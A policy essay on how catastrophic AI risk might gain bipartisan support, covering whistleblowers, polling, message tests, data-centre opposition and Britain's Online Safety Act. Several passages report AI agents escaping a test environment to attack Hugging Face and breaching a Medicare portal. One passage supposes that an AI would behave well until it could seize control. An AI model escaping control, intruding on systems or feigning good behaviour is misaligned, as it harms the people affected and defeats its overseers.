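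Scientists have meanwhile learned to connect particular disasters with warming by using climate models to estimate how likely an event was with and without human emissions. If the chance was *p₀* without them and is *p₁* with them, the share of the risk due to emissions is 1 − *p₀*/*p₁*. A study of the 2003 European heat wave concluded that emissions had very probably at least doubled the chance of such a summer, which makes that share at least one half. Researchers estimated that warming had made the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest at least 150 times more likely, so the share was more than 99%. In 2025 Misti Leon used such research in a lawsuit against oil companies over the death of her mother, Juliana, in that heat wave, which gave climate change an identified victim.

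None of this kept the parties together on climate policy. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, proposed a limit on greenhouse gases. Eight House Republicans voted for a bill with a similar limit in 2009. In 2022 no Republican in Congress voted for the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law the country had passed, although it also contained taxes and health measures that Republicans opposed.

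Part of the reason is that a legislator can comfort a flood victim without accepting that emissions caused the flood, since floods also happened before there were cars. It is also hard to single out a villain when almost everyone burns fuel. But the main reasons seem similar to those that divided the parties on guns. The issue had become identified with Democrats, and the remedies threatened coal, oil and gas regions that mostly elect Republicans. In 2025, Montana's Republican legislature rewrote the state's environmental review law to limit the effect of the young plaintiffs' victory.

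### Candidates for AI

A messenger about catastrophic AI risk would ideally have a real injury, a clear cause, personal innocence and appeal to both parties, as Lightner did. The table compares people and fictional characters who might take the role.

| Candidate | Real injury? | Clear cause? | Innocent? | Appeal to both parties? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | No | No, a forecast | Partly; some invented the methods | Yes, as expert witnesses |
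| Employees who resign | Lost job and shares | No, a forecast with inside knowledge | Partly; they helped build the systems | Some, but more among Democrats |
| Parents worried about the future | Not yet | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protesters and hunger strikers | Self-inflicted | No | Yes | Weak |
| People affected by AI agents' intrusions | Yes, but mostly minor | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Characters in fiction | Imaginary | Yes, in the story | Yes | Depends on the story |

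#### Scientists

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize, helped invent the methods behind modern AI. In July 2023, Bengio testified about its dangers to a Senate subcommittee whose senior members were Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. Hinton had left Google two months earlier to speak freely. Stan (2026) reported in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* that Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, who investigated a recent AI attack, would brief senators of both parties on 16 September.

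Like the Boston doctors, these scientists can explain a disaster nobody has seen, but the doctors were describing burns and radiation sickness, which they understood well. Bengio and Hinton are predicting how machines that do not yet exist will behave, and other experts disagree. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with them, dismisses the danger of extinction. A senator who doesn't want to act can cite LeCun, whereas nobody could dispute that Cari Lightner had been killed.

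#### Employees who resign

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at the AI company Anthropic who had previously worked at its rival OpenAI, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon said the companies' safety work could not withstand the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and he thought private companies should not make that choice alone.

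Coxon had made a sacrifice, though he had not lost a child. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months and surrendered his shares. He was also not innocent in the way a crash victim is, because he had spent three years helping to build the systems he was warning about. That experience is partly an advantage for a whistleblower, because it explains how he knows what his colleagues believe. He also had no obvious financial reason to disclose those beliefs.

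Current employees are easier to suspect. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Some readers took this for "fear marketing" because Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). But it would be poor marketing, because Hubinger also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Common Dreams reported that Alex Turner, who had left Google's AI laboratory DeepMind in June and so had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share price, gave the same account.

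Coxon also lacked a first request as simple as Lightner's task force. In interviews he asked for regulation, slower development and international cooperation, but these are large requests that a legislator could not grant quickly. Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's warning failed to say what anyone should do about it, which is a little unfair given those requests.

#### Parents

Parents who have lost nothing can still speak about the world their children will inherit. Bengio has said worry about his own children and grandson pushed him to speak out. In the documentary *The AI Doc* (2026), director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks researchers what kind of future his child will have.

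No group that could speak for a future catastrophe is more innocent than parents or more evenly divided between the parties. Parents also have a natural reason to care about people who will be alive in 2060, which most voters lack. But a worried parent can't tell a committee anything its members, many of them parents too, don't already know. The families suing chatbot companies can, which is why campaigners would like them to speak about future harm too.

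#### Protesters and hunger strikers

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike of about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and two other men began hunger strikes outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company stopped its research. A hunger striker's injury is real but self-inflicted, so it shows how strongly he believes in the danger, not that the danger exists. Reichstadter had also climbed a bridge in Washington in 2022 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling, which would probably make many Republicans less sympathetic to him.

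Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* argues that a movement needs compelling leaders and human stories, and that AI safety had neither in 2025. It suggests linking existing grievances, such as Hollywood writers' fear of replacement and the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit whom facial recognition software had wrongly identified. The article says that activists used his case to get cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco banned it in 2019, before Williams was arrested in January 2020. Williams had a clear complaint, but it was about police relying on bad software, and a listener would need several more steps to connect it to extinction.

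#### People affected by AI agents

AI agents are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In June, an OpenAI agent had also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age, OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor.

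These incidents have the clearest cause of any on the list, because the computers recorded an OpenAI agent entering the portal. They also involve software doing something its developers didn't intend, which is much closer to loss of control than a chatbot conversation is. But none of them caused a serious injury. A patient whose records an agent may have reached has a reasonable complaint about privacy, but in this case she could not vote for an American senator, and it is hard to imagine her photograph being shown at a Senate hearing.

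Hawley and Blumenthal could still use the incidents as evidence without a victim's story. They wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems. In the letter, Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), the senators wrote that rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the damage such software could do.

#### Fiction

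Films such as *The Terminator* showed people AI turning on its makers long before anyone worked on preventing it. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger look like entertainment, with heroes and killer robots. They also doubt the effect of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario co-written by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, because readers who have no feel for exponential growth will find its pace unrealistic.

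That objection will weaken if AI keeps improving as quickly as it has, since readers can compare the scenario with the news. *The Day After* is a better reason for caution. It had a larger audience than any AI film is likely to get on one night and could draw on the experience of cities that had actually been bombed, but it had little measurable effect on policy opinions.

### What the resignation changed

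Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with two earlier resignations. Jan Leike's complaint about safety at OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic warning that "the world is in peril", and his warning drew about 1 million views in two days.

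The messages were similar, so something else probably explains the difference. Lichtenberg points out that between Leike's resignation and Coxon's, most Americans had turned against the data centres that AI companies need. By September, 77% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about electricity prices. Lichtenberg also suggests an availability cascade, a process described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. In both explanations, the messenger plays a modest role. Hubinger's support and the attack on Hugging Face, advantages Leike did not have, probably also helped Coxon reach his audience, but the size of that audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

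#### Congress

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action that week. Most were Democrats, but Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Solender found several new or revived efforts by members of both parties, including a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require companies to build a "kill switch" into their systems. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed a ban on superintelligence with prison sentences of up to 20 years (Global News, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*, 2026).

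Republican leaders were unmoved. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should "not smother American innovation" and planned no vote on AI safety before the House left for the midterm elections. President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and compared it to his own impeachments. The Daily Wire (2026), a conservative site, described the reaction to Coxon as hysteria that would benefit only a few people.

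Coxon had critics in both parties. The senior Democrat on one House committee anonymously told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Members of Congress sometimes ignore bereaved parents, but they do not tell reporters that the parents are mistaken about their children's deaths.

Kokotajlo testified on 30 September to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley, a year after Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified to another of Hawley's subcommittees. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he says he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. He puts the chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He may be right, but a senator can reasonably ask for another expert's estimate, whereas Garcia and Raine were reporting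 things that had happened to them.

#### Public opinion

Surveys after the resignation found widespread fear of AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll of 2,064 American adults conducted for Politico on 13–15 September. Of those surveyed, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. About half thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if they slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted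 to slow AI down but not stop it. In another poll in October, reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to Coxon, because few pollsters had asked the same questions just before he resigned. Americans already wanted regulation. In a survey from February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65%, including majorities of both parties, thought the government had done too little about AI. Quinnipiac did repeat one question from March, on whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers had hardly changed, though a warning about extinction might not affect what people expect AI to do in their daily lives.

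The resignation also doesn't appear to have made AI a voting issue. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues people cared about. The poll was for a group founded by Alex Bores, a New York Democrat who favours AI regulation, so its sponsor would not have hoped for this result.

Party differences are still moderate. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Trump's. The gap on pausing development was wider, at 58% to 44%. Trump called the danger a hoax on the second of the poll's three days, so most of any effect on his supporters would have come after the poll.

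The longer trend is a bad sign for a bipartisan campaign. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. The latest figures are 61% and 44%. The gap has reversed and grown from 3 points to 17, almost entirely because more liberals are now concerned. Much of this change probably happened before Coxon resigned. But if the most prominent messengers persuade mainly liberals, more publicity could make AI safety look like a Democratic cause.

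A whistleblower can therefore have some of the effect that a victim has. Coxon got the attention of Congress and the press, and his warning helped revive bills that members had already written. But bereaved parents also made it embarrassing to oppose the GUARD Act, and Coxon did not do that for these bills.

### Would a smaller disaster supply victims?

An AI disaster that killed dozens or hundreds of people would leave survivors and bereaved families, and investigators could find its cause. Waging Nonviolence calls such moments trigger events and gives the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident as an example. Solender notes that in recent years Congress has mostly cooperated across party lines after crises.

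The history of drug safety shows how victims of past harm could help pass laws against future harm. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent that killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children. One mother, Maise Nidiffer, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt about the death of her six-year-old daughter, Joan. A bill to strengthen the drug laws, stuck in Congress since 1933, passed in 1938 with a new requirement that companies show a drug is safe before they sell it. Many people now want roughly the same rule for advanced AI. Victims in other countries can also have this effect. In 1962 Congress unanimously passed another stalled drug bill after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe.

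A disaster might also lead to the wrong law. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting by themselves. If terrorists used AI to make a weapon, Congress might respond with tougher penalties for terrorists and leave AI developers alone. Victims of a large disaster don't always unite the parties, either. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, in every congressional district, yet Republicans and Democrats divided bitterly over vaccines and masks.

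The strongest objection is that a smaller disaster may never come. A drug can poison 100 people without threatening everyone else, so Congress had time to learn from the deaths. An AI system trying to take control would have good reason to behave well until it could succeed, so the first unmistakable disaster might be irreversible. Hoping for a smaller disaster also means hoping that people die. Campaigners can prepare for a disaster without relying on one, as with the 1933 drug bill, which was already written when the poisonings happened. But those who think the first catastrophe could be the last have to win support beforehand, while legislators can still publicly dismiss a witness's warning.

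## Whether concern about present-day AI harms carries over to catastrophic risk

To win support before any catastrophe happens, campaigners could appeal to harms people can already see, such as a lost job, a noisy data centre or a teenager's death after months of talking to a chatbot. This could fail in several ways. A harm may worry people without making them act, or make them act without changing their opinion of catastrophic risk. Talk of catastrophe may also take attention away from people who have already been hurt. Researchers know a fair amount about which harms make people act and something about competition for attention. They have hardly studied whether concern about present harms carries over to catastrophic risk, which this strategy depends on.

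### Which harms move people to act

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four randomly selected messages and chose the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Participants saw each message about three times on average.

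Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest results and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Existential risk came last overall. Trippenbach and colleagues call it the weakest theme "across all demographics" in their abstract, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 in their detailed results.

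One of the least popular messages was a very short victim's story, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". A single sentence without a name or a face is a poor test of testimony like Megan Garcia's before a Senate committee, but the result is a reason not to assume that any personal story will do better than a plain statement of the risk.

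Forcing people to choose is useful because many would otherwise rate every message highly. But the results are only relative. Each question produces one winner and one loser, so if a message's score is its wins minus its losses, the 18 scores must add up to zero. Some themes will score badly even if all six would motivate people. The test also had no control group, so it can't show that any message made anyone more willing to act.

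Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, ran a trial in early 2026 that could show whether concern about present-day AI harms carries over to catastrophic risk. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, then measured how willing they were to act. By one summary of the results, environmental harm scored 100 on the group's index and human extinction scored 14. The index must be relative, since a score of 100 can't mean that every reader of the environmental material was ready to act. A score of 14 therefore doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act on extinction, and a relative index can make a small difference look large. The trial also measured action, and more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

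| Harm | Trippenbach and colleagues, United States | Social Change Lab, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Children | Second | Not a separate category |
| Relationships | Not a separate category | 38 |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 |

The main disagreement is about jobs, and it may be smaller than it looks. The American test had no environmental messages, so jobs might have come second there too. Trippenbach and colleagues also found in their focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought retraining was their own responsibility. That finding is closer to the British result than to the researchers' own ranking.

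Both organisations had an interest in the subject. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, and one of their co-authors works for a campaign agency. Their paper recommends more campaigns about everyday harms. Social Change Lab sought research funding through Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund. Its appeal listed the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors and said the lab's founder had worked extensively with the climate protesters Extinction Rebellion. A finding that environmental harm mobilises people best will please the lab's supporters, but the trial's random assignment and preregistered plan left limited room to influence the result. The finding that extinction came last is more secure, because two groups reached it in different countries with different methods.

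### Why extinction came last

Trippenbach and colleagues blame the three psychological barriers described earlier: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers outside their own experience. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these barriers affects how people respond to AI.

Their own results don't fit the first explanation well. Weapons of mass destruction also bring mass death to mind, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. Worldwide Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after hundreds of experts warned of extinction in May 2023, then rose in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. People were evidently willing to think about the death of a particular teenager.

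Underestimating exponential growth can't explain why inequality and mental health also did badly, though it might make extinction seem remote. A lack of personal experience can't explain their results either, since most people have some experience of both.

A simpler explanation is that many people think the danger is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked Americans how likely various AI harms were within ten years and how significant each would be if it happened. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but about equal in impact. Their view of the likelihood is a judgement about evidence, which may be right or wrong and can change with new evidence. Campaigners who blame a lack of concern on fear of death may overlook that their audience wants a reason to believe the warning.

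### Data centres

The high score for environmental harm is consistent with local opposition to data centres in the United States. By the middle of 2026, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were organising against them, and the number of groups had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. Local opposition held up over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. However, much of this construction was delayed rather than cancelled, and a company rejected by one county can apply in another.

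Opposition to data centres crosses party lines. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, about seven in ten Americans opposed having one near them. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, found that 55% of the elected officials who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts by early 2025 were Republicans and 45% were Democrats. As with opioids, members of both parties can see the damage where they live, and neither party had claimed the issue before they noticed it.

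Catastrophic risk seldom comes up in campaigns against data centres. Residents complain about electricity bills, water, constant humming, spoiled landscapes and deals that officials made without them. In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, Daisy Maldonado ran for local office against Project Jupiter, a planned $165 billion data centre, and won her primary in June. Bernie Sanders, who endorsed her, is unusual in campaigning both against data centres and for a ban on superintelligence.

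Some AI-safety campaigners envy these groups. A petition in one small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. PauseAI, which campaigns on the risk of human extinction from AI, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. The comparison is a little unfair to PauseAI, because attending a protest takes far more time than signing a petition. The residents' local council could also give them what they wanted, whereas no official in London can stop dangerous AI from being built elsewhere in the world.

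In the YouGov surveys, conservatives were no more worried in 2026 than in 2023 that AI would end humanity, though liberals were. If anger about data centres led to fear of catastrophe, conservatives' worry should have grown too, because they also live near data centres and many of them are angry. This is a rough test, and President Trump's attitude to AI may have kept conservatives' worry from growing, so it doesn't rule out some effect. It does count against Lichtenberg's suggestion that hostility to data centres prepared the public for Jacob Coxon's warning, since any such effect seems to have been mainly on liberals.

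### Is fear of losing control rising or falling?

Campaigners have quoted two incompatible accounts of public concern about losing control of AI. In one, concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. In the other, from Trippenbach and colleagues, it held steady at around 60%. Both rely on the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025.

The two accounts can't both be right about the same question. Trippenbach and colleagues compared Seismic's survey with a 2023 British government survey, and the other account probably also compares two surveys with different wording. Far more people say they are "concerned" about something than say it is among their main concerns. A real fall of almost half would also be surprising when other measures of worry about AI were rising, so neither figure is good evidence of a trend. The YouGov series is better evidence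 because a single pollster tracked the same concern over time.

Both accounts are now out of date, at least in the United States. In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, and about half of those were very concerned. Of all respondents, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, reported in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. Worry about jobs and doubt about the parties were both bipartisan in that poll, and few people trusted either party to manage AI.

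British attitudes toward AI also became more negative over three years, according to *AI*, a report by Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues on a June 2026 survey of 2,055 adults. Young adults used AI more than older adults did, but they were also more likely to limit their use, and they saw more risks than benefits.

The Quinnipiac figures also suggest that people don't need to feel harmed by AI before they worry about catastrophe. In the poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned about human survival, and 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. At least 20% of Americans were therefore worried about survival without expecting AI to do more harm than good in their own lives. Many of them may be only mildly worried, and they may have heard about harm to other people. But campaigners who assume that everyone must start from a personal grievance are leaving these people out.

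### Whether catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics of AI-safety campaigns have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms such as biased software and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in 2024 in three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI threatening humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the versions differed only in content.

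The table gives the effect of reading the headlines about extinction, compared with reading none. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | February: 3,000 Americans | May: 3,000 Americans and Britons | June: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
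| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made extinction seem more possible, but in most comparisons they did not reduce concern about immediate harms. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In February, the headlines even made AI seem more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants read only five headlines once, and years of alarming coverage might have a different effect. Still, the three large experiments give critics no consistent evidence that frightening people about the future makes them care less about the present.

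Concern about present-day AI harms could distract a legislature from catastrophic risks even if it doesn't distract voters. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. For example, a regulator with ten investigators can't assign all ten full-time to both chatbots and superintelligence.

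Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the warnings caused the neglect. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, examines the version in which warnings about extinction increase excitement about AI, and therefore investment. It offers a simpler account, in which ChatGPT's success both attracted the money and made people worry about extinction. Even if the warnings did increase investment, that would not show that anyone stopped dealing with present harms. In Congress, the same people often work on both present harms and catastrophic risks. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal sponsored the GUARD Act on children's chatbots and a bill to test advanced AI, and there is no sign that promoting one bill hurt the other.

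### Whether present harms make catastrophe believable

None of this shows that concern about present harms carries over to catastrophic risk, which is the direction campaigners want. Hoes and Gilardi measured how stories about extinction affect worry about present harms. Their published analysis does not test whether a story about a victim of present-day AI harm raises worry about catastrophic risk. They also found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups in a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding questions that people tend to answer alike. People therefore don't seem to have a single level of worry about AI that any bad news will raise.

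Trippenbach and colleagues hope for issue bundling, in which separate complaints merge into one demand. Their example is how air quality, biodiversity and energy security became "the environment". They call this a heuristic, not a prediction. The example is slightly awkward because the parties have since moved far apart on climate change. Waging Nonviolence (2025) found little sign of such merging in AI by the middle of 2025. Protests over wrongful arrests and other harms had stayed local, each addressing its own grievance.

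Google search data hint at a connection. Trippenbach and colleagues link a small peak in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025 to a much larger one for "AI suicide", which they attribute to news of Adam Raine's death. If they are right, some people who read about his death went on to wonder about human extinction. But they date the extinction peak to the middle of August, before the Raines filed their lawsuit on the 26th. Different people may also have searched for the two phrases.

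#### The dial tests

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups from the summer of 2026 that are the closest thing to a test of whether concern about present-day AI harms carries over to catastrophic risk. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The research firm tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups.

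The firm planned to begin with problems people already had, such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, and use the resulting credibility to introduce catastrophic risk. In the first round, in late July, this approach did not make a strong enough case for worrying about catastrophe. The script quoted warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

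For the second round, in August, the firm replaced the executives with the story of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Warnings that had seemed like scaremongering now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals. Participants began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The firm attributes this partly to its new script, in which it acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction.

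This evidence comes from focus groups and is weak. Engagious gives no figures for the size of the change, did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and altered other parts of the script between rounds. For example, it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The news also changed between July and August. A client or consultant hoping to find a winning message may also read too much into a few enthusiastic conversations.

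Even so, the failure in the first round is informative, because the firm expected the opposite. Participants already cared about jobs and children, and hearing about them again did not make catastrophe believable. They needed an example of AI doing something similar to what the campaigners feared. The attack on Hugging Face had no sympathetic victim, but it involved AI escaping its developers' control. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people doubted catastrophe was likely but not that it would be terrible. A grieving parent can make a harm feel more terrible, but that does not help much with an audience that already believes catastrophe would be terrible.

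The groups' responses also suggest that campaigners may not need concern about present-day harms to carry over to catastrophic risk. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies in the firm's recommended message include government risk testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not bind China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. As with the bills named after victims, though, participants give up nothing by agreeing to a sensible proposal. Someone who supports testing without fearing catastrophe may not mind much if Congress removes it from a bill.

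#### An experiment that would test it

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tells some people about a victim of present-day AI and then measures their concern about catastrophe. Designing one would not be difficult. Researchers could randomly give each participant one of six texts of similar length:

- an article that has nothing to do with AI
- the story of a teenager who died after using a chatbot
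- the same story with a paragraph arguing that the developer's failure to control the chatbot could be repeated, with far worse results, in a more powerful system
- statistics on teenagers and chatbots, with no individual in them
- an account of the attack on Hugging Face
- a direct argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

Everyone would then say how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and whether they supported safety rules for children's chatbots and compulsory testing of the most advanced models. They could also act on their views, for example by sending a message to their member of Congress about one of those laws. The researchers would ask the same questions again two weeks later, because horror can fade quickly.

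The main result to look for is how much of the story's effect on support for the chatbot rules carries over to support for testing advanced models. If the teenager's story raised support for the chatbot rules by 20 percentage points and support for testing by 2, one-tenth of its effect would have carried over, and campaigners would do better to talk about advanced models directly. If the version with the extra paragraph raised support for testing by 10 points, the story would be useful, but only with an explicit argument attached. Comparing the story's effect with that of the statistics would show whether the victim mattered or only the information.

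As with the charity appeals, such a study would need about 1,570 people for each text, or roughly 9,400 in total, to detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting a difference of the same size in how Republicans and Democrats responded would take about four times as many people, or 38,000.

Existing data may already answer part of this question. In each of Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, one group read only about immediate harms, and participants also rated existential risks. The article charts each group's average ratings from the June experiment but does not estimate how the immediate-harm headlines affected concern about extinction. Anyone could calculate this effect from the data, which the researchers have put in a public archive. The result would show whether a few headlines about harms such as bias and misinformation make extinction seem more likely, though not whether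 a parent's account of a child's death would.

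## Whether laws won by today's victims reach catastrophic risk

A law passed in response to a teenager's death might help prevent a catastrophe even if the death does not make voters fear one. Legislators who want to protect children from chatbots have to decide who is responsible for what an AI system does, and they usually give some agency the power to investigate. A later government can extend those powers to other dangers more easily than it could create new ones. The American drug law of 1938 is an encouraging example, because it followed deaths from a single medicine but covered every new drug. Some campaigners who hope AI law will widen in the same way cite Britain's Online Safety Act and the death of a schoolgirl, Molly Russell.

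### Molly Russell and the Online Safety Act

Molly Russell died by suicide in November 2017, aged 14. In January 2019 her father, Ian, spoke publicly about the posts on depression and self-harm that she had seen on Instagram. When the inquest ended in September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that she had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Leigh Day, the family's lawyers, said in the statement *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022) that the posts had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

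Walker was cautious and did not call social media the main cause. But unlike a settlement such as Megan Garcia's with Character.AI, his finding gave the Russells an official judgement, based on evidence heard in public, that a product had helped cause a death.

Two weeks later, Walker sent the report, *Molly Russell* (2022), to the government and to Meta, Pinterest, Snap and Twitter. In it, Walker asked ministers to consider an independent regulator, age checks, separate platforms for children and adults, and a review of how algorithms choose what children see (Leigh Day, *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action*, 2022). Ian Russell urged Parliament to pass the Online Safety Bill as soon as possible, and the bill became law in October 2023.

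The order of events weakens the claim that Molly's death produced the law. The government had published an internet safety strategy in October 2017, a month before she died, and by May 2018, before her father spoke out, it had promised legislation. The bill had been in Parliament for six months when the inquest ended. The Russells more probably helped to keep the bill from being abandoned during a year with three prime ministers, and to determine which parts survived. In November 2022, after complaints about free speech, ministers dropped the duties covering legal but harmful material seen by adults. They kept the equivalent duties for children, which applied to cases like Molly's.

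The Act was also broad from the beginning. It covers terrorism, fraud and child abuse as well as self-harm because ministers had planned a general law on internet platforms. Its breadth is therefore poor evidence that a law about one victim expands to other harms on its own.

### How the Act reached chatbots

But the Act has grown since then. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Act covers services on which people share material with each other, search engines, and sites that publish pornography. It doesn't cover a chatbot that only answers from its own model, unless the chatbot produces pornography.

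Sexualised fake images, rather than a suicide, led ministers to fill this gap. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been making such images of women and children, and Ofcom admitted that it lacked the power to deal with the chatbot. In February 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised to "shut a legal loophole", DW reported.

In March, the ministers Hanson and Levitt (2026) set out the new power in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*. It lets the government bring unregulated AI services under the Act either to reduce harm from illegal AI-generated material or to stop people using AI to commit "priority offences", which are serious crimes listed in the Act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 kept this wording, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. According to Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the law also made it a crime to make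 or supply chatbots that generate certain prohibited content.

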